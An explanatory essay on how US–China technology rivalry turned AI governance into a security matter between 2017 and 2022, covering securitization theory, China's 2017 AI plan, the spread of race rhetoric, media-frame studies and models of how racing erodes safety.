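# US–China technology rivalry and the securitization of AI governance, 2017–2022

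## What securitization means, and how AI was governed before the rivalry

Between 2017 and 2022, the US and Chinese governments came to treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security. Before that, US AI policy mostly meant research funding, jobs and ethics, and American and Chinese researchers often worked for the same companies. During this period, China published a national AI plan (in 2017), the US government blacklisted Chinese AI companies, barred some investments and prosecuted scientists, and China wrote countermeasures. By October 2022, the US government had also restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them.

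Scholars of international relations call this sort of change securitization. Someone presents an issue as a grave threat, an audience accepts the claim, and the government can then take measures that normal politics would not have allowed. Calling an issue securitized does not imply that the threat is either real or invented. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks do, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) points out, yet governments have securitized terrorism, using it to justify mass surveillance and wars, while mostly accepting road deaths as a fact of life.

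### The theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the full theory of securitization in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They are known as the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute in that city. The theory grew out of a dispute over what should count as a security issue. In the 1980s and 1990s, many scholars wanted to include the environment, welfare and migration. In his 1995 chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver thought this was a mistake, or at least a risk. He argued that because people associate the word "security" with defence and the state, calling pollution a security problem invites the state to take charge of it, which is "not always an improvement".

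Wæver therefore studied what happens when somebody in power calls something a threat. He drew on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of the speech act, an utterance that does something rather than describes it, such as making a promise, placing a bet or naming a ship. For Wæver, saying "security" is also a speech act. A state representative who says it claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against the danger.

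In the 1998 version the theory has four working parts:

- a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority, who makes the claim;
- a referent object, meaning the thing whose survival is supposedly at stake (typically the state, but it can be an industry, a national identity or an ecosystem);
- an audience, which accepts the claim or doesn't;
- emergency measures, which break with the procedures that normally bind the government.

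Claiming that something is a security threat is only a securitizing move. A minister makes such a move by calling a foreign company a danger to the nation, but it can fail. Securitization succeeds when the relevant audience accepts both the threat and the need for unusual measures. Much loose writing on the subject ignores the audience and treats every alarming speech as a securitization.

The audience is also the vaguest part of the theory. The survey article *'Securitization' revisited* collects several complaints about this, including one from Wæver, who conceded that the term needs a better definition. There is rarely just one audience. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, failed to win over the public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. So it helps to separate moral support from the formal mandate a government needs in order to act.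 It is also hard to tell whether an audience has accepted anything. One scholar in the survey proposed looking for a change in policy. This is practical but risks being circular, because if the new policy is the proof that the audience agreed, the agreement can't also explain the policy.

### One dramatic speech, or many dull decisions?

The main dispute within the theory is whether securitization needs a dramatic moment. Bourbeau (2014), in *Moving Forward Together*, describes two camps. The Copenhagen School and its followers hold that security is about exceptions, in which a leader declares an existential threat and extraordinary measures follow. The other camp, in which the sociologist Didier Bigo is the central figure, holds that security is mostly routine. Police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts, using their databases, turn an issue into a security problem by handling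 it as one, without anyone needing to make a speech. Jef Huysmans, in *What's in an act?*, called such practices "little security nothings".

The routine camp has good examples. *'Securitization' revisited* cites research on airport waiting zones, which look like exceptions to the ordinary legal order but which governments often set up through ordinary laws. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, adds that focusing only on speeches hides slow change. People learn what to regard as dangerous partly through bureaucratic practice, which does more than carry out what leaders have said.

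The routine view also has problems. Bourbeau finds little guidance in the literature on which administrative habits don't count as security practice, or on why policy sometimes changes abruptly. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, raises a different worry, about responsibility. If surrounding circumstances produce securitization, then nobody in particular has done it. To address this, Vuori separates what a speaker does *in* saying something from what the speaker brings about *by* saying it. An official declaration can change who has which rights and duties over an issue, even if it frightens no one.

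Bourbeau suggests that the camps describe different stages of the same process. A speech may open the matter and routine then lock it in, or officials may quietly change their practice and a speech later legitimize the change. This seems right for technology policy, where the instruments are licences, lists and visa rules. The United States was vetting exports to China long before AI was a concern. According to *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, American policy since the 1990s had been to approve sales for civilian use and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen the Chinese military. A new refusal under that policy is routine, but one that covers a whole country regardless of the buyer looks much more like an exception, even if the same officials issue it through the same procedures.

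### Four questions, and a trial run

All this boils down to four questions that a reader can put to any policy:

1. Who claims that something is under threat, and what is it?
2. Whose agreement did the measure need, and did they give it?
3. What did the government do that normal procedure in that field would not have allowed?
4. Did the claim make the measure possible, or was the measure coming anyway, through routine or through pressure from elsewhere?

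The lockdowns of March 2020 make a good test case because several governments took similar drastic steps within days of each other but explained them very differently. *The Politics of Exceptionalism* (Kirk and McDonald 2021) compares how political leaders in Britain, Australia and New Zealand justified closing borders and confining people to their homes.

Britain's response to Covid-19 looks at first like a textbook case of securitization. The health secretary, Matt Hancock, spoke of a war against an invisible killer, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, called the virus the biggest threat the country had faced for decades. The object under threat was the life of the population. The government went plainly outside normal politics when it took powers to detain people, ban gatherings and shut ports, then ordered shops to close and limited outdoor exercise to once a day. The public did not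 resist, and in a poll during the lockdown, 51 per cent said that the government was not being firm enough.

That last number doesn't fit the textbook case. About 200 scientists had already published a letter demanding tighter restrictions, and other European countries had moved first. The war talk probably did little to make the lockdown possible. Kirk and McDonald think it more likely that the government was catching up with what people already expected of it.

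New Zealand locked down when it had 102 cases and no deaths. Its prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, acknowledged that no government in the country's history had used such a power, yet she did not use the word "threat" in the core statements proposing and confirming the lockdown. She talked about managing risk and being kind. She also warned that tens of thousands of New Zealanders would die if the virus spread unchecked, which is a claim about grave danger even without the word "threat". Still, the case casts some doubt on the view that exceptional measures require the language of war.

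The choice between "threat" and "risk" matters for AI. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts a scheme that separates the two. Talk of a threat points to direct harm and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival. Talk of risk points to conditions that might lead to harm and justifies precautions and safety margins. In normal politics, by contrast, people weigh the issue against other goods and compromise. A government can believe both that AI systems might fail dangerously, a claim about risk, and that China might use AI to overpower it, a claim about a threat, but the two beliefs call for conflicting remedies.

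The pandemic comparison covers three wealthy island democracies over two weeks, so it can't show that security language never matters. Such language may well matter more for AI, because hardly any voter can check an official's claim about a rival's algorithms, whereas anyone could read the death toll in March 2020. The comparison is still a reason for caution about evidence, since a document full of national-security language can show who made a claim without showing whether the claim changed anything.

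### AI policy in 2016 and 2017

American AI policy in 2016 offers little answer to even the first of these questions. On 12 October the White House released *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council's Committee on Technology, after five public workshops and a request for public comment. Its topics, as listed by beSpacific, included using AI for social good, adapting the rules for automated vehicles, keeping applications fair and safe, and training a skilled and diverse workforce. EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quoted the report's conclusion that AI systems must be governable, open, understandable and consistent with human values. A companion document dealt with federal research funding.

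A follow-up report from the Executive Office of the President covered automation and employment. It credits the offices responsible for economic advice, domestic policy, the budget, and science, but no security agency, which suggests that AI was not treated mainly as a security problem at the time.

Outside government, AI governance typically consisted of lists of principles, and nobody had the power to enforce it. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to work out good practice together. In January 2017, researchers and executives met at Asilomar in California and agreed on 23 principles, including that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety and that states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

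Diplomats had held informal talks since 2014 on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The talks took place under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In December 2016 the treaty's member states, including China and the United States, agreed to set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in Geneva in November 2017.

Meanwhile, the two countries' AI industries had become closely connected. Microsoft had run a research laboratory in Beijing since 1998. In 2015 a team there devised the residual network, a widely adopted design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had an AI laboratory in Silicon Valley. Chinese direct investment in the United States reached a record in 2016, and as late as December 2017 Google announced a new AI research centre in Beijing.

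The military was already interested in AI in this period, but that interest did not yet dominate the rest of AI policy. Kot notes that some analysts date the AI competition to around 2014, when the Pentagon adopted its Third Offset strategy, a plan to widen America's technological lead over Russia and China.

### Why AI is hard to classify

The security framing could take over so fast partly because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Many things are dual-use, including trucks, but AI's two uses are unusually hard to separate because often they differ only in the data and the customer. Software that finds tumours in scans or cars in street photographs uses much the same methods as software that finds vehicles in drone footage. An inspector can count missiles, but can examine a trained model, or the building that houses it, and learn little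 about what its owner will do with it next year.

Advanced chips matter because training a large AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and the best chips do far more of them per second and per unit of electricity than older ones. Few firms can make these chips because a leading-edge factory costs billions of dollars, requires years of experience to run, and depends on specialized machines that only a handful of suppliers sell.

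Kot explains the whole rivalry by the difficulty of telling civilian from military uses of a technology. The explanation starts from the security dilemma, in which a state arms or prepares to protect itself, its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and prepares in turn, and both end up less safe. The harder it is to tell the two uses apart, the worse the dilemma gets. Kot adds that this difficulty depends on the country as well as the technology. Where private firms must comply with the state, and where civilian and military industry share people, money and research, outsiders have less reason to believe that a civilian product will stay civilian.

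Military–civil fusion is the Chinese state's programme for sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, in both directions. Xi Jinping, China's leader, raised it to a national strategy, and in January 2017 the Communist Party set up a central commission under him to push it forward. Officials in Washington took this to mean that a sale to a Chinese AI company might be a sale to the Chinese army, and that they had no reliable way of finding out.

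How far that inference holds is disputed. Governments announce more integration than they achieve, and the United States wanted something similar. The Pentagon had opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015 to buy from start-ups. Kot also concedes that a single case study is a weak basis for a general theory, and that it risks a false contrast between American free markets and Chinese state capitalism. The argument does explain why American officials could come to distrust claims that Chinese technology was civilian, but whether they judged the danger correctly depends on how strong China's AI was and how much of it reached the army.

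## How AI came to be described as a race, 2017–2019

Most American accounts of an AI race with China start from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, published on 20 July 2017. Within four months, American executives and former officials were citing its dates as a timetable for overtaking the United States. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states that one of them will win. The plan contains some race framing, but less than many of its American readers found in it.

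### The Chinese plan

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by a group of specialists in Chinese technology policy, appeared within two weeks. The State Council had set goals for three dates:

| Year | Goal for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
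| 2030 | China is the "world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The yuan figures are targets for the size of the industry. They are easy to mistake for government budgets, which they are not.

The State Council wrote that "AI has become a new focus of international competition" and that China should build a "first-mover advantage". It argued that the major developed countries were already treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and national security. That hardly describes the White House report of October 2016, but it is closer to the Pentagon's Third Offset strategy.

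Much of the plan had little to do with rivals. The State Council wanted AI to help with an ageing population, health care, pollution and the courts, and to detect threats to "social stability", which in practice meant surveillance. It wanted companies to choose the technical direction, and it promised AI laws, ethical norms and safety assessment by 2025. It also endorsed military–civil fusion and wanted AI to strengthen national defence. The State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers.

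The Chinese government also came late to AI. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* traces the enthusiasm for AI to March 2016, when a Google program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in front of more than 280 million viewers, most of them Chinese.

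### From Putin to the American AI Initiative

The most famous line about the AI race came from Vladimir Putin, Russia's president. On 1 September 2017, in a televised lesson for the start of the school year, he said that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". The organizers expected more than a million schoolchildren to watch the lesson, which also covered icebreakers and space rockets, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). Putin also called a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how, as AP's *Putin* (2017) reported. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits his remark with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics. That gives it too much credit, since China's State Council had published its AI plan six weeks earlier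 and Russia was a minor force in AI. But Putin did describe a much larger prize for leading in AI than the State Council had.

On 1 November Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, spoke at a Washington conference on AI and security. He said that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, that in 2025 "they will be better than us", and that by 2030 China would dominate the AI industries, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017). Another report of the talk, *‘Didn’t we invent this?’*, says that Schmidt immediately told the audience that the Chinese government had said so, though people usually quote the forecast as his own.

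The plan's goal for 2025 was for *some* Chinese technologies to lead the world, which is well short of "better than us". A month later, *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from CNAS, the think tank that had hosted Schmidt, went further and stated that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025. The plan's date for general leadership was 2030. Anyone could have checked the claim against a public translation, whereas threat inflation is usually associated with secret intelligence and missiles that turned out not to exist.

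Schmidt disliked the term "arms race" because AI is not in itself a weapon. But Bob Work, the Pentagon's deputy secretary until that summer, told Breaking Defense that the federal government had to respond at its highest levels, as it had when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt and Bob Work* (2017) relayed the interview under a headline about AI's "Sputnik Moment".

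Sam Altman, a co-founder of the research laboratory OpenAI, made a much stronger claim in private. In 2017, he told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work that people do, and the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs. Altman said OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch". This account of private conversations was published years later, so it is weaker evidence than a speech.

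In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate about how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of users. When asked about Chinese internet companies, he called them "a real strategic and competitive threat". He warned that the United States would fall behind them if its rules prevented companies from innovating in areas such as facial recognition.

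By then the language was spreading fast. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed 62 academic publications, along with major policy documents, and traced the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in Wired. The paper distinguishes this phrase from plain talk of a race or competition. Two countries can compete to sell better software without either feeling endangered, but talk of a "cold war" or an "arms race" is a securitizing move because it presents the other state as a threat.

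Kai-Fu Lee's bestseller *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, falls mostly on the commercial side of that line. Lee had run Google's business in China and now invested in Chinese start-ups, so he was not a neutral judge of them. He argued that the great discoveries in deep learning had already been made, mostly in North America, and that the next phase would reward those who applied them. He thought China had the advantage in that phase because of its abundant data, ruthless entrepreneurs and helpful government. The book is also about mass unemployment, which Lee thought would hit both countries.

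The United States responded officially on 11 February 2019, when President Donald Trump signed the executive order that created the American AI Initiative. The order told federal agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open up data and computing power, train workers and help to set technical standards. It provided no new money. It did not name China, but it called for protecting critical AI technologies from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

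### Who used the race, and for what

Dean Garfield, who led a trade association of large technology companies, complained of a new "hysteria" in Washington about losing the lead to China. Many of those companies sold to China or manufactured there, so a panic could seriously hurt their business, but others found it useful.

One use of the race framing was to argue for more public research funding. In February 2020 the White House promised to raise non-military AI research spending to $2 billion a year by 2022, and campaigners wanted more. Fortune (2020) observed that Schmidt and several politicians appeared to be stoking fears of Chinese dominance to make the case for higher spending. Schmidt held investments in AI start-ups and a large stake in Alphabet. These interests gave audiences a reason to ask for better evidence than a timetable from a Chinese planning document, though they didn't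 make his argument wrong, and he may well have believed it.

The defence sector also invoked competition with China. The contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, sponsored an article in The Atlantic that presented the technological contest as at least as consequential as the space race. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when asking technology companies to work with the military. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell data and AI services to the Pentagon, later argued for a larger military AI budget on the same grounds. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024, according to Transformer. The lobbying may have contributed, but the increase alone doesn't show that it did, because AI was also improving and the armed forces had been interested in it since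 at least 2014.

The use furthest from national defence was resistance to regulation at home. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favours tighter rules for large technology companies, documents it in three areas:

- **Antitrust.** A press photographer captured Zuckerberg's notes for the 2018 hearings, which included a prepared answer to calls for breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, made a similar point in public, saying that Chinese companies were "not going to be broken up".
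- **Privacy.** Companies argued that limits on personal data would handicap them against Chinese rivals with free access to it. They could quote Lee, who said that Chinese users were more willing to trade some privacy for convenience. Lee had also said that China punished people who sold private data, perhaps more harshly than the United States did.
- **Facial recognition.** Zuckerberg's warning to the Senate concerned rules on consent. Zuckerberg did not oppose asking users for special consent, but wanted room for American companies to experiment.

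Each speaker treated a company's freedom of action as part of the nation's strength, a large step for which there was little evidence. China was writing data-protection laws, and from 2020 its regulators took action against Alibaba and Tencent, two of its biggest technology companies, for anti-competitive behaviour. Sandberg was strictly correct that China would not break up its technology companies, but the state was not indulgent towards them.

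The argument also met resistance in Washington. In July 2021, President Biden rejected it in his executive order on competition, which stated that the answer to foreign monopolies was not to tolerate domestic ones. Later that year, after an industry group had described proposed antitrust laws as a national-security problem, twelve former security officials signed a letter making a similar case. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations that large technology companies funded or were linked to. Congress passed neither the antitrust bills nor a general privacy law, but it had been failing to pass privacy laws for years before Chinese AI became part of the debate.

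People also used the idea of a race to justify opposite policies. Transformer describes how, in the 2020s, the AI company Anthropic called for tighter limits on chip sales to China so that democracies would stay ahead, while the chip maker Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world. By then, talk of a race had become so common in Congress that the Republican Blake Moore wondered aloud whether the term still meant anything. Mollenkamp's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* describes the hearing at which Moore asked, "What strategies do we have?"

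### Counting the metaphor

Vivid quotations can make a metaphor look more common than it is, so researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted how often articles described AI development as a contest between governments or companies. Their 2020 study, *Mainframes*, covered more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. They sorted the passages they found by purpose: to explain the world, to argue for a change, or to criticize the metaphor itself.

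The number of articles using the competition frame rose over the period, but the share of AI articles using it peaked in 2015, two years before the Chinese plan. Most writers used the frame to explain rather than to argue for change. Among Americans who used it to argue for change, the largest groups came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, which is broadly consistent with the list of sponsors above. Among foreign institutions, the French and Russian governments used it this way most often, more than the Chinese government did, but the articles came from three English-language outlets, which are a poor source for Chinese officials' statements.

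Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. They searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020. They compared four frames, with these results:

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 0.5% |
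| Economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common frame, with 728 of its 1,702 uses in 2020. But more than 95 per cent of the articles had no recognizable frame, and many of these were plain business news.

The method counts some material unrelated to China and misses some that is relevant. The software looked for words such as "arms race", "battle" or "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI. It would count an article about Google battling Amazon over AI, but could miss a long essay on Chinese ambitions if those words weren't close enough to a mention of AI. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, had the most uses, with 380, more than a fifth of the total. It seems unlikely that most of those were about China.

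The 2015 peak still shows that the Chinese plan cannot have started the race talk, though the plan did supply a named rival and a set of dates. A frame that appears in one article in eighty can matter a great deal if senators and generals use it, and article counts are a poor measure of that influence.

*A 'New Arms Race'?* (Nguyen and Hekman 2022) compared 3,055 news texts from the Washington Post and the South China Morning Post. The American paper was more critical of AI, while the Hong Kong paper presented it more as a source of economic growth and global influence. This difference matches the emphasis of the 2017 plan, though an English-language paper in Hong Kong is only a rough guide to mainland opinion.

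### Was China racing?

In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, disputed the narrative that China is racing the United States to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and to turn it into lasting world dominance. His central claim, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), was that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

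That scenario depends on several assumptions, some of which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes from Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper. AI must be able to speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows, and beyond some point the leader must be able to hold that lead indefinitely. Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that such a point is plausible. The dispute is over whether the Chinese government has been acting as though it believed in one.

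The case that China has not joined a race to AGI rests mainly on recent evidence, set out in an article in Transformer. The article draws on a paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it is not independent of his work. China's "AI+" initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for AGI. The government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project would probably require. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors.

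A strategy written in the 2020s makes Altman's claim of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI hard to believe, though it can't prove what Beijing wanted in 2017. If the Chinese state had been running a crash programme in 2017, it is odd that it had still not concentrated its computing power nine years later, after ChatGPT had shown what large models could do.

One argument against attributing the race framing to American lobbyists is that the State Council's own 2017 plan described AI as a field of international competition and said China should be first by 2030. Xi Jinping used similar language at a Politburo meeting in April 2025, when he called AI "a strategic technology" (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, said of China's stated ambitions that a country that announces it will do whatever it takes to surpass the United States is "going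 to get a response".

Chinese military writing strengthens the reply. The Chinese armed forces have adopted the idea of "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI does much of the work of finding targets, directing unmanned weapons and advising commanders. China's defence white paper of July 2019 placed intelligent warfare "on the horizon", and He and Heeks quote Chinese military figures who called such capabilities "a focal point in major power competition". Later evidence suggests that this was more than theory. A report described on CSET's *The AI race* (2026) page examines thousands of requests for AI-related proposals that the armed forces published in 2023 and 2024. So many requests probably reflect a real intention to buy AI systems, though they don't show that the armed forces can use them in battle.

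The reply is weakest on state spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, but Chinese announcements mix budgets with loans, investment funds and local governments' promises. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised at least 1 trillion yuan in financing for the AI industry over five years. The sum is huge, but it is not a research budget, and much of it may go to ordinary factories and data centres.

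The two sides are partly arguing about different races. China was openly competing for industrial leadership by 2017, and both countries' armed forces were preparing to use AI. Only the claim about a race to superintelligence lacks good evidence for these years, and of the Americans quoted above, Altman alone was making it. Schmidt and Work were talking about industries, economic growth and national power. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore a stronger criticism of the American debate of the 2020s than of the 2017 debate, whose smaller faults were misreading dates and habitually treating plans as accomplishments.

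Whether the contest is a race remains disputed. Arbel and Tokson (2026) deny that it is in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. Tan and Li report in *In AI race vs US, China eyes victory in lower prices* that Chinese AI leaders increasingly describe themselves as running a different race, for lower prices and wider use. Even the United States has not raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship some advanced chips to China under certain conditions. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that even if China is not racing, it may feel compelled to start if it becomes convinced that the United States is, a risk that applies equally to 2017.

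## Why critics thought race talk would make AI less safe

Some researchers worried about race language almost as soon as American executives began to use it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about a race from the risks of an actual race. They dated the paper 15 November 2017, two weeks after Schmidt's speech in Washington.

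Critics thought talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing yet. An official who believes the country is in a race may see a safety test as lost time. Chatham House later added that once people assume AI development is a race, it is hard for them to ask whether winning would be good. A real race is a separate danger, however it began, because competitors can gain speed by cutting corners on safety and governance, and the rivalry may end in conflict.

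Winning an AI race might be dangerous too. Arbel and Tokson argue that to win a military AI race in any lasting sense, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or credibly threaten it with annihilation. A country could also come first with a system it could not control.

Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI race can bring one about by setting off a security dilemma. This is their answer to the view that such talk is harmless because, if China was racing anyway, American silence would hardly have slowed it down. A person could consistently hold that view and still fear a race.

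### Arms race or technology race?

A Google search for "AI arms race" found fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by November 2018, according to Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*. Many specialists thought the phrase was wrong.

Heather Roff, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), called the arms race frame inaccurate and potentially dangerous. An arms race is a military build-up in which each side reacts to the other's weapons, but AI is many technologies, and most of their uses are probably not military. A contest to develop or adopt a technology first, whatever its use, is a technology race.

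In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) compared AI spending with a numerical definition of an arms race. The political scientist Michael Wallace had defined an arms race in 1979 as abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more comparable states, driven by their rivalry. Normal growth was 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeded 10 per cent and could reach 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

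The conclusion still follows even though that figure is a share and Wallace's test is about growth. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a year, its total budget would still have grown by less than 1 per cent. AI spending alone might well pass the test, since the Pentagon's AI request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024. But new budget lines often grow quickly from a small base.

Scharre did think countries might be in a technology race, and that the race mattered. Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent. The gains eventually turned into military power.

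Zwetsloot and colleagues, reviewing Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*, objected less to the definition of an arms race than to zero-sum thinking and inflated estimates of Chinese strength. They feared that a return to a Cold War mindset would lead governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early.

Scholars have largely accepted the objection to the term "arms race". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found broad agreement that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though it could include one in military applications. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) had predicted many AI arms races among many countries rather than a single contest between America and China.

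### What Scharre still feared

Scharre rejected the term but still worried about the competition. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he had argued that the real danger for each country was that everyone would rush to deploy unsafe systems because they thought they were in a race, not that the country would fall behind.

He feared, among other things, that if one army let machines decide when to fire, its enemy might have to do the same to react as quickly, even if the machines decided badly. Stock exchanges had a similar problem with automated trading, which contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading, but no regulator can impose a pause on two armies.

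His other fear was skipped testing. The V-22 Osprey is a military aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The case shows that armed forces do skip tests to save time. It is weaker evidence that races make them do so, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival.

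### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of how racing erodes safety, is older than the US–China rivalry over AI. It describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

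A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the best team leads the next by Δ. How careful can the leader afford to be? To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the rival must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also what the rival can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety until the rival is indifferent between the two:

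*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*

Subtracting *s* from both sides leaves Δ = *es*, so *s* = Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

In the middle row, if the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the rival could overtake it by choosing 0.3. Overtaking would be worth 0.3 to the rival and staying behind only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the rival would take the gamble. If the leader chose 0.5, both options would be worth 0.2 to the rival, and the leader would be just secure.

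Every team in the model judges the danger correctly, but the most capable team, which wins, still gives up safety to stay ahead. The model also suggests that a politician who persuades the public that a rival's success would be a catastrophe raises *e*, which can increase the chance of disaster even if neither side's technology has changed.

### Is it safer not to know?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Each team draws its capability at random from a range starting at zero. The wider the range, the less a team can gain by skimping on safety. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

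| Enmity and range of capability | Know nothing | Know own | Know all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, range 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, range 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capability, including their own. They can't tell when cutting safety would decide the race, so they have less reason to cut it deeply. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety, but a weak team wins only if the others are weak too. When teams know everyone's capability, even a strong leader cuts safety if the runner-up is close. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the second row.

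Later work casts doubt on whether teams should tell rivals nothing about their progress, as this would imply if taken literally. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) dropped the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. Their model includes luck and a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how reliably a small advantage leads to victory. In their formula, a team that is 0.3 ahead after subtracting safety wins about 57 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, and about 95 per cent when it is 10.

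When the model includes luck, public information is less risky than private information except in highly decisive races. Teams sometimes learn that they are close and slash safety, but this effect is usually outweighed by teams competing less when they learn that they are far apart.

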